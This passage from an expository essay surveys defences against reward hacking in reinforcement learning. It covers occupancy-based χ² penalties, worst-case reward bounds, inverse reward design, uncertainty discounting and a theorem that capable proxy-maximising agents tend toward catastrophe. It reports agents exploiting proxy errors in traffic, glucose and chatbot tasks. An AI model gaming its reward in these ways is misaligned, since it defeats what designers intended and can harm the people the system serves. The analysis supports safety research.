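Neither estimate helps if U* is not a reward over the given states, because it then has no direction in the polytope. In the example of the two junctions where the robot's turns should match, the designer could analyse a larger MDP that records the first turn. U* has a direction in that MDP, but it is at a right angle to every reward that ignores the first turn. The rule then allows only changes that keep U* at 0.5, which is what a robot earns by tossing a coin at each junction. This blocks the reward that sends the robot left and then right, which would lower U* to 0,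 but it also blocks the reward for left turns, which would raise U* to 1.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues measure the proxy's error over the situations that a reference policy visits. Their definition of reward hacking requires a positive correlation r between the proxy and the true reward in those situations, which excludes absurd proxies such as −U*. A result counts as hacking only if its true reward is lower than the reference policy's.

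If the new policy raises the proxy by g, they prove that the true reward rises by at least

(1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²) χ²))

with both gains in standard deviations under the reference policy. The divergence χ² is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new policy's share of visits / reference policy's share) − 1

This punishes behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more heavily than the usual KL penalty does. Suppose the new policy spends 10% of its time on something the reference policy does 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.14 and χ² is 0.82. If the reference policy does it only 0.1% of the time, the KL divergence rises to 0.37 and χ² to 9.8. The policy that exploited a heavy-tailed error had a KL divergence of only 0.0024, but its χ² would be about ten million.

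The penalty also compares the states the policies visit, whereas the usual one compares the actions they would take in the same state. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly less insulin than the reference policy at every step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement in general.

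The penalty relies on a second network, which learns to tell situations the new policy visits from those the reference policy visits. Its output estimates how much more often the new policy visits each situation than the reference policy does, and the agent loses reward for situations it visits unusually often. Training alternates between this network and the policy network. Each true reward in the table is the median of five runs with the best penalty strength.

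| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

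In the traffic task, the χ² penalty on visits closed 84% of the distance between the reference policy and the agent trained on the true reward. It closed 86% in the glucose task but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the grid world, the penalised agent did better than one trained on the true reward, so training on the true reward had not found the best policy. For the chatbot, each response is a single action, so penalties on visits and on actions are the same.

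These figures somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength based on the true reward it achieved. Liu and colleagues point out that a designer who doesn't have the true reward can't do this.

Liu and colleagues derive a formula for the worst true reward consistent with r under any given policy. This reward is low where the agent goes more often than the reference policy does, after allowing for what the proxy explains. They substitute it into the agent's objective, so the agent directly maximises its guaranteed result. With r = 0.9, g = 1 and χ² = 2, their guaranteed gain is 0.46, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound gives 0.43.

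The newer bound is never lower, but it doesn't certify any additional policy as safe, because both bounds are positive exactly when g is greater than √((1 − r²) χ²). This condition is the stopping rule in another geometry, where the correlation r is the cosine of the angle between the proxy and U*, with each situation weighted by how often the reference policy visits it. The designer still needs to know the size of the error, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and chose ones ranging from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

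The correlation gives no information about situations the reference policy never visits, so in theory an agent should avoid them completely. In the experiments, some agents still entered them because the second network had not trained long enough, and longer training reduced the problem. The guaranteed accuracy of the network's estimates improves with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the part of the error that depends on sample size takes 16 times as much data.

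Neither bound covers a U* that depends on something missing from the state. Suppose that at the first of the two junctions, the reference policy and a new policy each choose a turn by a fair coin toss. At the second, the reference policy repeats its first turn and the new policy takes the opposite one. Both turn left half the time at each junction, so their visits are identical and χ² is 0. A penalty on visits therefore has no effect, although U* falls from 1 to 0 under the new policy.

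A second version of Liu and colleagues' method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commute time and acceleration in the traffic task. This rules out far-fetched rewards, and the worst-case weights show which features the agent is neglecting, so the designer can revise the proxy. But when the researchers judged the agents by rewards that included features absent from training, this version did worse, while the general version lost little. The general version is therefore the better choice for a designer who suspects that the list of features is incomplete.

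### Treating the written reward as evidence

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced *inverse reward design* in a 2017 paper of the same name. The agent assumes that the designer had particular situations in mind and probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the training environment. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely each possible true reward is. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent acts cautiously in unfamiliar states, where the true reward is uncertain, and can ask the user about them. The survey also reports less reward hacking in the original experiments.

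Suppose a robot trained in a hall with an ordinary floor now works in one where a shortcut across glass saves 3 points. The robot initially assumes a 20% chance that crossing glass loses the designer 10 points. The written reward doesn't mention glass, but it would have worked equally well in the training hall whether or not crossing glass was harmful, so the robot's estimate stays at 20%. Crossing gains 1 point on average but could lose 7, so a robot that plans for the worst plausible reward stays off the glass.

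The omission would be stronger evidence that glass is harmless if the training hall had contained the same short cut. Suppose the designer could either ignore glass or penalise it enough to keep the robot off, and the odds of choosing one reward over the other were e raised to the difference in the U* they lead to. If glass were harmful, ignoring it would have led to a U* of −7 instead of 0, so the designer would almost certainly have added the penalty. Since the designer didn't, the chance that glass is harmful would fall from 20% to about 0.02%.

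That inference is wrong if the formalism has no way to mention glass. The designer would then have written the same reward however much glass mattered, so the chance should stay at 20%. Inverse reward design can represent this limit, because one of its inputs is the set of rewards the designer could have written. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the set of possible true rewards can differ from that set. An agent can therefore consider a U* that the designer's formalism couldn't express, which the angle and correlation methods don't allow.

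The method needs a list of possible true rewards and a starting probability for each, but it doesn't need a single limit on the error. Somebody has to think to include rewards that depend on glass, and the robot has to be able to detect glass. The robot whose state doesn't include the vase would still break it.

Another proposal uses disagreement as a warning that the reward may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives each action the score

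μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

where μ is the action's average estimated value, σ_m measures disagreement among several learned estimates of that value, σ_h measures disagreement among human annotators, and λ, α and β are weights. The method assumes that large errors in the reward come with large disagreement.

That assumption often fails when the formalism is at fault. With enough data, every least-squares reward for the corridor robot gives corridor A a value of 8, so the learned estimates agree. Annotators who judged different nights would disagree, because A is worth 10 on some nights and 2 on others, with a standard deviation of 3.5. If λβ is 0.1, their disagreement lowers A's score to 5.9, below B's 7. The robot then takes B every night and earns 7 per trip instead of 8. The formula also raises the score of an uncertain action when its value is negative. For example, an action worth −10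 would score −5 if the denominator were 2.

The evidence for the method is weak. In Singha's largest grid world, visits to misleading high-reward squares fell by 93.6%, but the average reward fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha regards the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided those squares, but the comparison doesn't report how often it reached the real goal. The annotators were also synthetic.

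### Should designers limit optimisation itself?

Marklund and colleagues argue that a capable enough agent with a fixed objective over outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe unless the designer limits its capability. In their model, the designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment completely and finds the policy that maximizes expected proxy reward.

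They compare this agent with two others. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a randomly chosen reward might rearrange the whole world to do so. They call a result catastrophic if its average U* is below some threshold V between the averages these two robots achieve.

Their main theorem says that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if it contains at least

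D / p

bits of information about U*. The quantity D is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability ε, where ε is roughly the U* to expect from maximising a random reward. The chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome, averaged over possible environments, is at most p. Dividing by p matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy has to identify enough safe ones for the agent to have a safe option left.

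If V is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so people would need to make at least 4 billion comparisons. Marklund and colleagues suggest the real figure could be far higher. For a coding agent, an outcome is a whole future of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the designer might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

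The theorem also applies to restricted formalisms. A reward with five terms and ten possible weights for each has 100,000 versions, so choosing one conveys at most 17 bits. When D is 4 bits, even the best version can be safe only if p is at least about a quarter.

The theorem assumes that U* is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The second assumption is implausible, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike most others. Marklund and colleagues relax it by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, so that p becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group. They argue that if the outcomes in a group were all attainable in the same environments, p would still be tiny, at least in a deterministic environment.

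This argument fails for many groups that people care about. No agent could produce one exact sequence of power-grid readings in most environments, but a capable agent could keep the power on in nearly all of them. If all the sequences in which the power stays on formed one group, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would fall to about 4 bits. The theorem shows that catastrophe follows if preferences are hard enough to generalise, but it doesn't establish that human preferences are that hard to generalise.

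Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful. They penalise the agent for moving away from the best policies available without knowledge of the environment or of U*. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then any amount of information above zero is enough for some proxy and some penalty strength to give a better average result than the uninformed policies. But the theorem doesn't give the penalty strength to use with the proxy a designer actually has, or the size of the improvement.

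The remaining objection is that nobody can set the limit without knowing the error. This applies to every method here that relies on a single limit, whether that limit is an angle, a correlation or a penalty strength, and Maier and colleagues make the same point about when to stop training. A limit that is too strict is safer than one that is too loose, but it can prevent useful discoveries. An agent that must stay close to familiar behaviour is unlikely to find a cure that no doctor has thought of, and finding such things is the main reason to reward outcomes.

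Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy while the agent works, using people's reactions and their answers to the agent's questions. This can correct a badly chosen weight and keep an average up to date, but if the reward is defined only over corridors, no number of updates will make it depend on sleepers.

When mistakes do little harm, a designer can find a reasonable limit on optimisation by trial and error. The agent optimises a little further each time, people rate a sample of its behaviour, and the designer goes back a step when their ratings fall. Pan and colleagues' agents sometimes changed their behaviour abruptly as they became more capable, so one step too far can do a lot of damage. If an agent runs a power grid, the first bad step might cause a blackout, so the designer has to choose the limit before seeing any evidence of where the harm begins.
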